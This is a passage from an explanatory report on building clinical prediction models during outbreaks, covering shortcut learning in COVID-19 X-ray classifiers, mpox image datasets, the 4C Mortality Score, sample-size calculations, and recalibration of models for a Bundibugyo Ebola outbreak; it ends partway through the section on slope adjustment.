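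Of the 61 studies, 16 took their comparison patients from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model can separate the two groups by ribcage size. Roberts, quoted by the University of Cambridge, said that telling children from adults was all such a model could usefully do. A table of ages by diagnosis would reveal the problem, but 26 of the 37 neural-network studies did not report the demographics of their training and test groups. Healthy adult controls also make the task too easy, because doctors need help telling COVID-19 from other pneumonias, not from healthy lungs.

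Merging collections caused further problems. Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for collections assembled from other collections and released under a new name. One such set combined several others without its makers noticing that one component already contained another. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on a second may then be testing on training images, as happened in one of the 13 studies that reported an external validation. Anyone could upload images to many of the public repositories, so nobody could be sure that the patients had COVID-19. Images taken from journal articles also lean towards severe and unusual cases, because those are the cases doctors write up.

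Private data avoided some of these problems but came from few places. Of the 32 studies that used any, 21 had data from mainland China and none had data from an African country. The other 11 used data from France, Iran, the United States, Belgium, Brazil, Hong Kong and the Netherlands.

Roberts and colleagues judged all 62 papers harshly, by a strict standard. They left out papers that documented their methods poorly, including some in leading journals, so they could have missed a sound model with a bad write-up. They also rated any model trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as having a high risk of bias on sample size, though few hospitals could have collected that many in spring 2020. But 45 of the 61 studies had a high risk of bias in their choice of patients alone, which a better write-up would not have fixed.

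### X-ray models that recognised the source

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) set out to measure how much of a model's apparent skill comes from such faults. Using two datasets, they trained neural networks the way the published COVID-19 models were trained.

| | X-rays with COVID-19 | X-rays without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
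| Dataset I | 408, from 262 patients, taken from journal figures and websites | 112,120, from 30,805 patients at one hospital in the United States |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from 1,015 patients at several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270, from 63,939 patients at one hospital in Valencia |

Dataset I is built the same way as the data behind several well-known models. All its positive images come from one source and all its negative images from another, so even a trivial difference between the sources separates the two groups. Dataset II was supposed to be better because all its images came from one region.

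The researchers tested each network on unseen images from its own dataset and then on the other dataset. DeGrave (2024) reports the AUROCs in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Networks trained on Dataset I scored 0.992 on Dataset I and 0.76 on Dataset II, losing about half of their performance above chance. Networks trained on Dataset II fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Nine other network designs showed similar drops, including some built specifically for COVID-19.

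To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right, the arrows in images from journals, and the edges of the picture. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

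Other explanations for the drop did not hold up. Simpler models, which have less capacity to pick up irrelevant detail, lost as much. So did networks tested only on positives in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the drop cannot be explained by infected patients in Valencia having normal-looking lungs. The design of the first dataset was close to the worst possible, and a model trained on better data might lose less. However, an AUROC of 0.76 in a new hospital may overstate how well the networks detect COVID-19. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well in the new hospitals as in the old. Staff often take X-rays from the front when patients are too ill to stand, so a model could pass an external validation by detecting which patients those were.

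Simple checks at the collection stage can catch much of this. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which public collection an image came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68. Any score well above 0.5 on images without lungs means that the groups differ in something other than disease.

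*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* turns the idea into a routine test, using classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property. If such a classifier can separate positives from negatives, that property is a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. One of those three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images in Dataset II, so passing the test probably rules out shortcuts only for the properties tested and the particular negatives paired with the positives. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free program that summarises a large collection and picks out images for staff to check by hand before training.

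These tools find faults but cannot replace missing patient data. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every institution in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, collected from the start with the model's purpose in mind.

### Photographs of mpox

When mpox, a viral disease that causes a blistering rash, spread worldwide in 2022, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues gathered 228 photographs from news sites, other websites and published case reports for *Monkeypox Skin Lesion Detection Using Deep Learning Models* (2022). Of these, 102 showed mpox and 126 showed chickenpox or measles. News photographs tend to show dramatic rashes, whereas a patient who needs a diagnosis may have two or three spots.

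Thieme, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning algorithm to classify skin lesions from mpox virus infection*, used a much larger dataset of 139,198 images, of which only 676 showed mpox. Most of the mpox images came from the scientific literature, news articles and social media, while the non-mpox images came from dermatology collections. An image's source was therefore correlated with its diagnosis, much as in the X-ray datasets. The network identified 91% of the mpox images in the test set and 89% of those the researchers took themselves, which came from 12 men.

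Skin tone matters because redness, an early sign of many rashes, is harder to see on dark skin. Thieme and colleagues report that performance held across skin tones, but with so few mpox images, the number in any one tone group is small. In 2023, Ali, Ahmed and colleagues presented a second collection of 755 images from 541 patients, and altered the colours of their training images to imitate a wider range of skin tones. This may stop a network from treating skin colour as a clue to the diagnosis, but it can't show the network how a lesion looks on dark skin, where the contrast and the colour of a healing spot are different. Mpox has long been most common in Central and West Africa, so photographs from clinics there, with each patient's skin tone recorded, would help more than recolouring.

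### A protocol agreed before the outbreak

Most of these faults are hard to repair afterwards but fairly easy to prevent if hospitals know what to record before the first patient arrives. The International Severe Acute Respiratory and emerging Infections Consortium (ISARIC), a network of clinical researchers, worked with WHO to have a study protocol and a standard form ready for any severe new infection, including a list of existing illnesses to ask about. The protocol's entry criterion was a "high likelihood of infection", because nobody could assume that a test for an unknown pathogen would exist.

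*Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* (Knight, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes patient records collected in the United Kingdom. Recruitment began on 6 February 2020, within a week of the country's first confirmed cases, and eventually covered 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. An RT-PCR test existed by then, and the organisers trained hospitals to enrol only proven cases. Staff entered consecutive patients, which prevented them from selecting the cases they found interesting. By 20 May the dataset included 35,463 adults with usable outcomes, of whom 11,426 (32.2%) had died in hospital.

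The researchers included only patients admitted at least four weeks before they extracted the data, and counted those who still had no recorded outcome as alive. There were 1,275 such patients, or 3.6%. If all of them had died, the death rate would have been 35.8%, so the assumption could not have distorted the result by much. The same assumption would have been indefensible for the Bundibugyo file of 1 July, in which more than half of the patients had no outcome.

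From 41 candidate predictors, they dropped those that hospitals had often failed to record and kept eight that mattered most. They filled the remaining gaps by multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other measurements and so carries the uncertainty into the result. The outcome was the 4C Mortality Score, which a doctor can add up at the bedside:

| Predictor at admission | Points |
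|---|---|
| Age | 0 below 50, then 2, 4 and 6 for each decade, 7 from 80 |
| Male sex | 1 |
| Other illnesses | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Breaths per minute | 1 from 20, 2 from 30 |
| Oxygen saturation below 92% | 2 |
| Reduced consciousness | 2 |
| Urea in the blood (mmol/L) | 1 from 7, 3 above 14 |
| C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation (mg/L) | 1 from 50, 2 from 100 |

A 75-year-old man with diabetes scores 14 out of 21 if he is fully alert, takes 24 breaths a minute, and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea of 8 and a C-reactive protein of 120.

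Knight and colleagues tested the score on 22,361 patients who entered the study after 20 May. Of the patients with 3 points or fewer, 1.2% died, compared with 61.5% of those with 15 or more. The man in the example is in the group with 9 to 14 points, of whom 31.4% died. The score's AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.786 in the development data. A more complex machine-learning model that used many more predictors reached only 0.779. Predicted and observed mortality were both 30.1%.

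The test was less independent than the dates suggest, because the researchers split patients by when they entered the study rather than when they fell ill. Everyone in the test group had been admitted to hospital by 1 June, and many were probably spring patients whose records arrived late. The 4C score was also only modestly better than older tools. E-CURB65, a pneumonia score, reached 0.764, although only 1,553 of the patients had all the measurements it needs. Xie's model was usable for fewer than one patient in ten because most lacked the same blood test that was missing in London. The 4C score's main advantage was that it used measurements British hospitals already took, which the researchers could identify from the patient records.

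The study's size and standard form also allowed checks that a single hospital could not have made. Ethnicity was recorded for about nine in ten patients, and the AUROC was higher in every minority group (0.81 to 0.85) than among white patients. Clinicians decided whom to test, so their judgement affected which patients were recorded, and Knight and colleagues warn against using the score outside hospital. The form did not ask about high blood pressure or earlier strokes, which later proved potentially relevant, so a form written in advance needs room for additions. The score appeared in September 2020, seven months after the first patient entered the study and well after the first British wave.

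Nobody has yet reported a comparable file for Bundibugyo. By late August the detailed records included the national laboratory's symptom study and the files of the treatment trial. Trial participants tend to differ from other patients because they have to reach a centre alive and agree to take part. Mugisha and colleagues argue that research can run alongside an emergency response if ethical review, data systems and community engagement are in place beforehand. They cite a trial of Ebola drugs in the DRC between 2018 and 2020, which recruited during an active outbreak in the same two provinces.

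### A minimum set of fields and checks

Three nurses running a treatment centre in protective suits cannot fill in long forms. The following fields are enough to avoid, or at least expose, the faults described here, and staff should also collect them for people who test negative.

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| One patient number on the form, every sample and every image | Results cannot be matched to patients, and duplicates go unnoticed |
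| Site, and date and time of assessment | A model may learn to recognise the hospital |
| Reason for testing, and the case definition in force | A new rule looks like a change in the disease |
| Age, sex, pregnancy and, for skin images, skin tone | Missing groups stay hidden |
| Dates of first symptoms and admission | Early and late patients look alike |
| Contact with a known case | Selection at the gate can reverse the meaning of a symptom |
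| Temperature, pulse, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and alertness, with the time of measurement | The model has no predictors, or has ones measured too late |
| Date, type and result of every test, with the Ct value if there is one | Wrong labels cannot be found or corrected |
| Treatments and their start dates | Good care looks like mild disease |
| Died, went home, transferred or still in hospital, with the date | Nobody can tell an open case from a survivor |

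For images, staff should also record the device and view and keep the original file, because compression and cropping leave traces that a network can learn.

Before training anything, a modeller can run these checks in a day or two:

1. Count the people who arrived, had a test, were admitted and have a complete record, and compare age, sex and severity at each step.
2. Tabulate positive and negative patients by site and by age group. A site with only one kind of patient should find the other kind or stay out of the training data.
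3. Try to predict the diagnosis from information that should be irrelevant, such as the site code or an image with the lungs or the lesion blacked out. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the file contains a shortcut.
4. Search for duplicate patients and images, and keep everything from one patient on the same side of the split between training and test data.
5. Calculate the death rate three times, with the open cases counted as survivors, counted as deaths and left out. If the answers are far apart, wait, or use a method that allows for unfinished stays.
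6. Plot the weekly number of cases, their average age and their death rate, and mark the dates on which the case definition or the test changed.
7. Have a clinician who cannot see the predictors recheck a random sample of the labels.

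## Working out how many patients are needed

A dataset can pass all of these checks and still be too small. Wynants and colleagues found too few patients in 67% of the prognostic entries in their COVID-19 review, and the systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* describes neglect of sample size in prediction research generally.

For decades the usual guide was to have ten events, meaning patients with the outcome, for each model parameter. By that rule, a model with ten parameters that predicts death needs data that include 100 deaths. The rule comes mainly from simulations in the 1990s that examined the accuracy of a model's weights more than that of its predicted risks. Researchers have since proposed other minimums, from fewer than ten events per parameter to 50. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the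 sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, argue that no single ratio can work, because the number of events needed also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors predict it.

### Four calculations

Riley and colleagues replace the rule with four calculations and take the largest result. The inputs below are for a model that predicts death from Ebola, which kills about half of patients.

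| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| p | Number of weights that the team considers (candidate parameters) | 10 or 30 |
| φ | Share of patients who have the outcome | 0.5 |
| R² | Expected fit in new patients (the Cox-Snell version); 0 means no better than giving everyone the average risk | 0.1 |
| R²max | Highest R² possible for that φ | 0.75 |
| S | Shrinkage factor, explained below | 0.9 |
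| n | Number of patients needed | The result |

The value of p is usually larger than the number of predictors. A predictor with three categories takes two weights, and so does a curved age effect. Predictors that the team tried and dropped also count, because each one was another opportunity to fit a chance pattern in the data. The 4C Mortality Score has eight predictors, but its developers started with 41 candidates. With an R² of 0.1, 41 parameters would require about 3,500 patients, and the developers had ten times as many.

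| What the calculation limits | Formula | n for 10 parameters | n for 30 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the overall death rate, to 5 percentage points | (1.96/0.05)² × φ(1 − φ) | 385 | 385 |
| Average error in patients' predicted risks, to 5 points | exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln p − ln 0.05)/0.544] | 588 | 1,627 |
| Overfitting, to a shrinkage factor of 0.9 | p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)) | 849 | 2,547 |
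| Exaggeration of the model's fit, to 0.05 | As above, with S = R²/(R² + 0.05 R²max) | 248 | 744 |

The third calculation usually determines how many patients are needed, as it does here. An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, and S is the factor by which they need to be shrunk towards the average to be right for new patients. Suppose the average risk of death is 50% and the model's sum for a patient is 2, which gives a risk of 88%. If S is 0.9, the sum should have been 1.8 and the risk 86%, which is a tolerable error. If S is 0.45, the sum should have been 0.9 and the risk about 71%.

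The formula comes from a rough estimate of how much of a model's fit is noise. The likelihood-ratio statistic, LR, measures how much better a model fits than the average risk does. Even a useless predictor raises LR by about 1 on average, because it picks up chance patterns. In a model with p parameters, about p of the LR is therefore noise, and the share that will recur in new patients is S = 1 − p/LR. A model with ten parameters needs an LR of 100 for S to reach 0.9. LR grows with the number of patients, n, according to LR = −n ln(1 − R²/S), where R²/S is the inflated fit that the team will see in its own data. With R² at 0.1 and S at 0.9, each patient adds about 0.118 to LR, so it takes 849 patients to reach 100. With 30 parameters, LR has to reach 300, which takes 2,547 patients.

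The number of patients needed depends heavily on R², which the team has to guess before it has data. The regression on age and viral load from Mangina had an AUROC of 0.74, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.17 when half the patients die. At that R², a model with ten parameters needs about 470 patients. But AUROCs from small studies tend to be too high, so Riley and colleagues advise choosing a low R². *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* examines a related weakness, which is that the formula gives too small a sample size when very good discrimination is assumed.

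*Development and validation of a prognostic model*, a study on predicting long COVID symptoms, gives an example of this calculation for a new disease. With 12 parameters, an R² of 0.15 and a stricter S of 0.932, the study needed 1,006 patients, about 222 of them with the outcome.

Diagnostic models need data on many more people when infection is rare among those tested. Riley and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy complication that affects 5% of women. A model with 30 parameters and an R² of 0.05 needs data on 5,249 women, 263 of whom have the condition. The same calculation would apply at an Ebola centre where 5% of arrivals are infected. The outbreak had 263 confirmed cases by early June, but a team would also have needed equally careful records of some 5,000 people who turned out not to have the virus.

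### When the outbreak reached these numbers

The table below compares three targets with the Congolese counts. The first, 385 patients, is enough to correct the overall risk that an existing model predicts.

| Target | Patients | Confirmed cases passed it | Recorded deaths and recoveries passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an existing model's average risk | 385 | 27 May to 7 June | 17 to 24 June |
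| New model, 10 parameters | 849 | 14 to 17 June | 1 to 14 July |
| New model, 30 parameters | 2,547 | 19 to 25 July | 25 July to 26 August |

WHO counted 808 confirmed cases on 14 June and 896 three days later. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola cases top 2,400 amid continued transmission* (2026) gives 2,423 cases for 19 July, and its *DR Congo Ebola cases top 3,000* (2026) gives 3,075 for 25 July. Part of that last increase came from officials merging provincial databases, which Global.health notes made the national count rise sharply around 22 July. As a result, nobody can tell from the totals on which day the 2,547th patient was confirmed.

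Usable records came later than any date in the table, because the last column includes deaths in the community, which probably left few bedside measurements. Of the 3,075 people confirmed by 25 July, 1,910 had died or recovered and 755 were in hospital or isolation. Xinhua does not account for the other 410, who may have been at home or whose paperwork may have been late. The only sizeable clinical dataset known from June, the national laboratory's symptom study, covered 505 patients, enough for about six parameters at an R² of 0.1.

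By December, the outbreak had about 9,700 recorded outcomes, several times the number either model needed. The sample would be large enough, though, only if staff had taken bedside measurements from enough of these patients.

### Flexible methods and penalties

A logistic regression with ten predictors has about ten weights to estimate. A random forest averages the votes of many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Both also search for cut-off points in each predictor and for combinations of predictors. This lets them find patterns that a regression misses, but it also gives them far more ways to fit noise. Riley and colleagues cite a simulation in which machine-learning methods could need more than ten times as many events per predictor as regression, and some remained unstable with over 200 events per predictor.

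Penalising large weights during training can reduce overfitting. Ridge regression pulls all the weights towards zero, while the lasso can also set some to exactly zero, which drops those predictors. Bayesian regression gets a similar effect by starting from a prior belief that most weights are small and updating it with the data.

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, examined how well these methods work on small datasets. They used a realistic artificial population of women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, 68% of whom had a bad outcome. They drew 1,000 samples of 75 women and 1,000 samples of 456, the minimum according to the overfitting calculation. They built a model with nine predictors (ten parameters) on each sample and tested it on 100,000 other women. The calibration slope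 in the table is the shrinkage factor observed in those women. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower one means predictions are too extreme, and a higher one means they are too close to the average. The brackets show the range covering 95% of the models.

| Method | Slope, 75 patients | Slope, 456 patients | AUROC, 75 patients | AUROC, 456 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.45 (0.17–0.83) | 0.89 (0.69–1.14) | 0.68 | 0.75 |
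| Ridge | 1.80 (0.34–7.15) | 1.10 (0.82–1.50) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Lasso | 0.95 (0–3.18) | 0.99 (0.76–1.33) | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.27 (0.35–4.02) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 (0.60–1.42) | 1.63 (1.26–2.09) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.18 (0.07–0.24) | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The best possible model had an AUROC of 0.76. With 75 patients, the lasso looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, but a team has only one dataset, and the calibration slope it gets could be anywhere from 0 to about 3. The penalty cannot fix this because the team has to choose its strength from the same 75 patients. If the predictors happen to fit those patients very well, the team will choose a weak penalty when it needs a strong one. The lasso's choice of predictors is unstable for the same reason. No penalty can correct wrong labels or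 a dataset drawn from the wrong kind of patient.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the flexible methods because the researchers generated the outcomes from a logistic regression, which left no complicated patterns for the trees to find. The trees would do relatively better in a disease where, for example, a high viral load was dangerous only in older patients, but 456 patients would probably still be too few to show it.

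### Two models and one patient

A model can perform well on average even if its predictions for individual patients would change greatly with a different training sample. Suppose a dataset of 200 Ebola patients includes six pregnant women with failing kidneys, three of whom died. A model that relied on those six alone would give the next such woman a 50% risk of death. Another sample of the same size from the same outbreak could easily have included one death among six, or five, and the model would then have given her a risk of 17% or 83%. Regression reduces this variation by also learning from the other 194 patients, but does not remove it, because the prediction combines many weights, each of which would differ in another sample.

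The medical statisticians Richard Riley and Gary Collins drew attention to this problem in 2023 and distinguished the stability of a model's average predictions from the stability of its predictions for groups and individuals. The four calculations mainly help keep the average predictions stable. In the pre-eclampsia simulation, the 95% range of predicted risks for the same woman was on average 66 percentage points wide with ordinary regression on 75 patients, and still 25 points wide with 456. With gradient boosting, it was 88 points wide at both sizes.

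The instability is also greater for some groups of patients than for others. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined a model of acute kidney injury with nine parameters. The minimum sample size was 511 patients, and the dataset had 795. The expected 95% interval around a patient's risk averaged 13 percentage points wide for white patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. For some individuals it exceeded 70 points. Asian patients also had, on average, a 19% chance of being placed on the wrong side of the treatment threshold, compared with 10% for white patients.

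One way to explain such an interval to a doctor is to give the number of similar patients it corresponds to. *Effective sample size* (2023) defines this as the number of people with the same predictor values whose observed death rate would be as uncertain as the prediction. For a predicted risk of 40% with an interval from 20% to 60%, that number is about 23, even if the model was trained on thousands of patients.

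A team can check stability by refitting its model on many resampled versions of its data and plotting the range of risks predicted for each patient. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy called bagging, which averages the predictions of the refitted models. The average is steadier, but doctors can no longer read the model as one set of weights, so the paper aims to stabilise a single model instead. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) develops similar checks for machine learning.

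### Bootstrap and cross-validation

Resampling can also estimate how much worse a model will do on new patients like those in the dataset. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. Build the model on all n patients and calculate its AUROC on the same patients. This apparent AUROC is too high.
2. Draw n patients from the dataset at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
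3. Repeat the whole modelling process on this sample, including any choice of predictors and any penalty.
4. Calculate the new model's AUROC on its own sample and on the original dataset. The difference is the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the apparent AUROC.

If the apparent AUROC is 0.82, and models fitted to resampled data average 0.84 on their own samples and 0.78 on the original data, the optimism is 0.06 and the corrected AUROC is 0.76. The same steps work for the calibration slope.

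Cross-validation divides the patients into, for example, ten equal groups. The team trains a model on nine groups and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this with each group in turn, so that every patient's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that patient. Repeating the whole process with new divisions makes the result depend less on how the patients were grouped. The team still trains the final model on all the patients.

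Both methods fail if part of the modelling happens before the resampling. For example, if a team searches a thousand random facts about each patient, picks one that matches every outcome by chance, and then cross-validates, that fact will match in every group and the model will get a perfect score.

Many teams instead set aside a random 30% of their patients as a test set. With 500 patients and 140 deaths, that leaves 350 patients for training, so the model is worse than one trained on all 500, and the test set contains only about 42 deaths. If the AUROC on the test set is 0.75, its 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.84, and a different random split would give a different figure. The test also isn't independent in any useful sense, because the held-out patients come from the same hospitals and weeks as the training patients. Riley and colleagues advise against splitting and recommend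 developing the model on all the data, with the bootstrap for internal validation. With tens of thousands of patients, the loss of data from splitting hardly matters.

### How little a small test set proves

The uncertainty of an AUROC depends on the number of patients n, the share φ who have the outcome, and the AUROC itself, written C. A common approximation for the standard error is:

SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C))] / (n²φ(1 − φ))

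The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For a test on 100 patients, of whom 28 die, an AUROC of 0.75 has an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.86. The model could be worse than age alone was in the London study (0.76) or one of the better COVID-19 models, so the test could not show whether it was worth using. Narrowing the interval to 0.70 to 0.80 takes about 450 patients.

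Assessing calibration takes even more patients. If a model predicts 28 deaths among 100 patients and 28 occur, the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.37. The true death rate could be about a quarter lower than predicted, or a third higher. Narrowing the interval to about 0.9 to 1.1 takes roughly 1,000 patients.

An older rule of thumb was to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, report that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers, and recommend calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting. In the method from *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, researchers set a target precision for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes,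 the calibration slope, the C statistic and the net benefit, calculate the sample size needed for each, and take the largest as the minimum. The slope often requires the most patients. The long COVID study needed 988 patients for an interval 0.35 wide around a slope of 1, which would still allow true slopes from about 0.83 to 1.18.

Where half the patients die, estimating either the ratio or the AUROC with the precision described above takes nearly 400 patients, and estimating the slope may take more. North Kivu, the closest to a separate test population in the Bundibugyo outbreak, had 165 confirmed cases on 10 July and 775 in late August. A team with a model ready in July would have had to wait several weeks for enough patients to test it adequately there, even with complete records for every patient.

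### Newer methods and the size of an update

The four calculations give the number of patients needed for good performance on average, so a team that follows them exactly may still build a model that performs poorly. Methods from 2025 and 2026 are often designed for assurance instead, meaning a high probability that the one model the team builds will be good enough. In the pre-eclampsia example, a Bayesian ridge model built on 456 patients had a 70% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that chance to 90% took about 1,000 patients.

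The 2026 framework of Riley and colleagues uses simulation to find how many patients are needed. Researchers planning a model specify its predictors, how these are distributed among patients, and a plausible reference model. A computer then creates a large artificial population, draws a sample of the planned size, builds the model by the planned method, tests it on the population, and repeats this about 1,000 times. Because the simulation includes the model-building method, the framework works for random forests and neural networks as well as regression.

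Nobody knows the reference model for a new disease, but the framework lets the team enter several candidates and weight them by plausibility. Its developers did this with four versions whose C statistics ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess, though the result can be no better than the guesses.

*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight approaches on three example problems and found little agreement. For a problem with ten predictors, an outcome in 6.3% of patients and an AUROC of 0.82, the estimates for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients. Two programs that aimed for the same calibration slope with the same assurance gave 940 and 3,510. Machine-learning methods needed five to ten times as many patients as regression on average. Some of the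 spread comes from the approaches having different targets, but any single result is only a guide to the order of magnitude. Shamsutdinova and colleagues also point out that existing methods handle missing data poorly. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) addresses this problem, which matters for any dataset put together during an emergency.

Updating an existing model takes fewer patients than building one if the team estimates fewer parameters. If it changes only the average risk and keeps all the weights, the first of the four calculations is enough and requires at most 385 patients for a margin of five points. The team can also multiply all the old weights by one common factor, which adds a single parameter. Re-estimating every weight takes as many patients as building a new model. The 2025 method of Riley and colleagues suits updates well because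 the old model supplies the expected weights that the team would otherwise have to guess. The team can then calculate how wide the interval around each patient's risk will be for a given n. The width generally shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Part 2 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, published in December 2025, extends the method to outcomes that depend on time, such as days until death.

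These formulas cover only random error. On 24 June the Congolese totals included 442 patients with a recorded outcome, more than the 385 needed to update a model's average risk. But deaths reach the records sooner than recoveries, and 69% of those patients had died. A team that had reset an old model's average risk to 69% would therefore probably have set it too high, and adding more patients of the same kind would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the bias.

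### Whether an outbreak can wait

A doctor in Bunia in June could fairly object that patients were dying while statisticians asked for 849 records. The simulation partly supports this objection, because a model trained on fewer records can be useful. Treating every woman with pre-eclampsia as high-risk achieved 88% of the best possible net benefit. Ridge regression averaged 92.5% when trained on 75 patients, which is more than a third of the possible gain over treating everyone as high-risk, and 98% when trained on 456. But results from individual datasets of 75 patients ranged from 86% to 98%, so some teams would have done worse than by treating everyone as high-risk, with no reliable way of knowing it. Ordinary regression on 75 patients did no better on average than treating everyone as high-risk, and gradient boosting did worse even with 456.

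A team that cannot wait can use fewer predictors. With only age and viral load, and an R² of 0.17, about 95 patients are enough to limit overfitting, so the minimum becomes the 385 needed to estimate the overall death rate precisely. The team should choose those predictors from earlier knowledge of the disease, because picking the two that look best in its own data would cause overfitting again.

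It can also show the uncertainty. A doctor who sees "60%, could be 35% to 80%" probably won't move a patient out of a monitored bed based on that number, but may still use it to choose whom to check first. A model is unsuitable for use if its interval for most patients includes the treatment threshold.

The team can instead start with an existing score, which needs no training patients. The score may still rank patients well in the new disease even when its predicted risks are wrong, and those risks can be corrected once a few hundred patients have complete follow-up. For Bundibugyo, based on the counts, a fair comparison between such a score and a new prognostic model probably could not have begun before August. How much an older model from a related disease can help in the meantime depends on how similar the two diseases are.

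## Adapting models from related diseases

Transfer learning adapts a model trained on a data-rich disease (the source) to a new disease (the target). It helps only to the extent that the same signs predict the same outcome in both. Low oxygen saturation predicts poor outcomes in almost any lung infection, so a model that relies on it has a fair chance of working for a new one. A viral load measured for one virus, however, may mean little for another.

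### From an unchanged score to a retrained network

The more data a team has on the new disease, the more of the old model it can change. The options below are ordered by how many new patients they need, from fewest to most.

| What the team does | What it estimates from new patients | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the old score unchanged | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adjusts the intercept | One number | Risks that are too high or too low on average |
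| Adjusts the intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also risks that are too extreme or too close to the average |
| Refits with a penalty | A small correction to each weight | Also weights that are wrong for the new disease |
| Fine-tunes a neural network | New values for thousands of weights, starting from the old ones | Also the way the network combines measurements |

Adjusting the intercept or slope does not change how a score ranks patients, so the AUROC stays the same. A score that ranks patients badly in the new disease needs to be refitted or replaced.

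Even an existing score used unchanged must be tested on patients with the new disease. NEWS2 did about as well as the new models among the London COVID-19 patients. However, Youssef (2024) found that existing early warning scores predicted poorly in COVID-19 patients in *Machine learning infrastructure and methods to support patient care*, an Oxford thesis based on large hospital datasets. Newly developed machine-learning models predicted deterioration better, and transfer learning made it possible to train models on patients without COVID-19.

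### Adjusting the average risk

Suppose that 30% of patients in the source data died and that 48% of the new patients die, which was the crude death ratio for Bundibugyo on 26 August. The odds of death are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, in the source data and 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, among the new patients, which is 2.15 times as high. The logarithm of 2.15 is about 0.77, so adding 0.77 to the model's sum for every patient multiplies each patient's odds by 2.15. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.54, so the new risk is about 35%.

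This is an approximation, because shifting every patient's log-odds by 0.77 does not move the average risk by the same amount as shifting one average patient. If half of the source patients had a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, the average would be 30%. After the shift, the two risks are 19% and 68%, which average 44% instead of 48%. Reaching 48% requires a shift of about 0.99, which turns the 20% risk into 40%. The error is larger when the old model separates patients better. A team with individual records can avoid it by choosing the shift that makes the total predicted deaths equal the observed deaths.

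The calculation also assumes that the new patients are as ill on arrival as the old ones were, and that more of them die only because the disease is deadlier. If more of them die because they are older or have more virus in their blood, the model already predicts higher risks for them, and the shift counts the difference twice. The right comparison is between the new patients' death rate and the average risk the model predicts for them.

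Finally, the new death rate may be wrong. Gavi's *Just how deadly is Ebola?* (2026) warned on 1 June that the 10% fatality rate in early reports of the Bundibugyo outbreak might be misleading. Using that rate would have cut the patient's 20% risk to 6%. By July, 68% of closed cases had ended in death, and using that rate would have raised the risk to 55%. The 48% figure is also doubtful here because it includes people who died in the community, while a model for treatment centres needs the death rate among admitted patients.

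### Adjusting the slope and the weights

The next step up uses the formula

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

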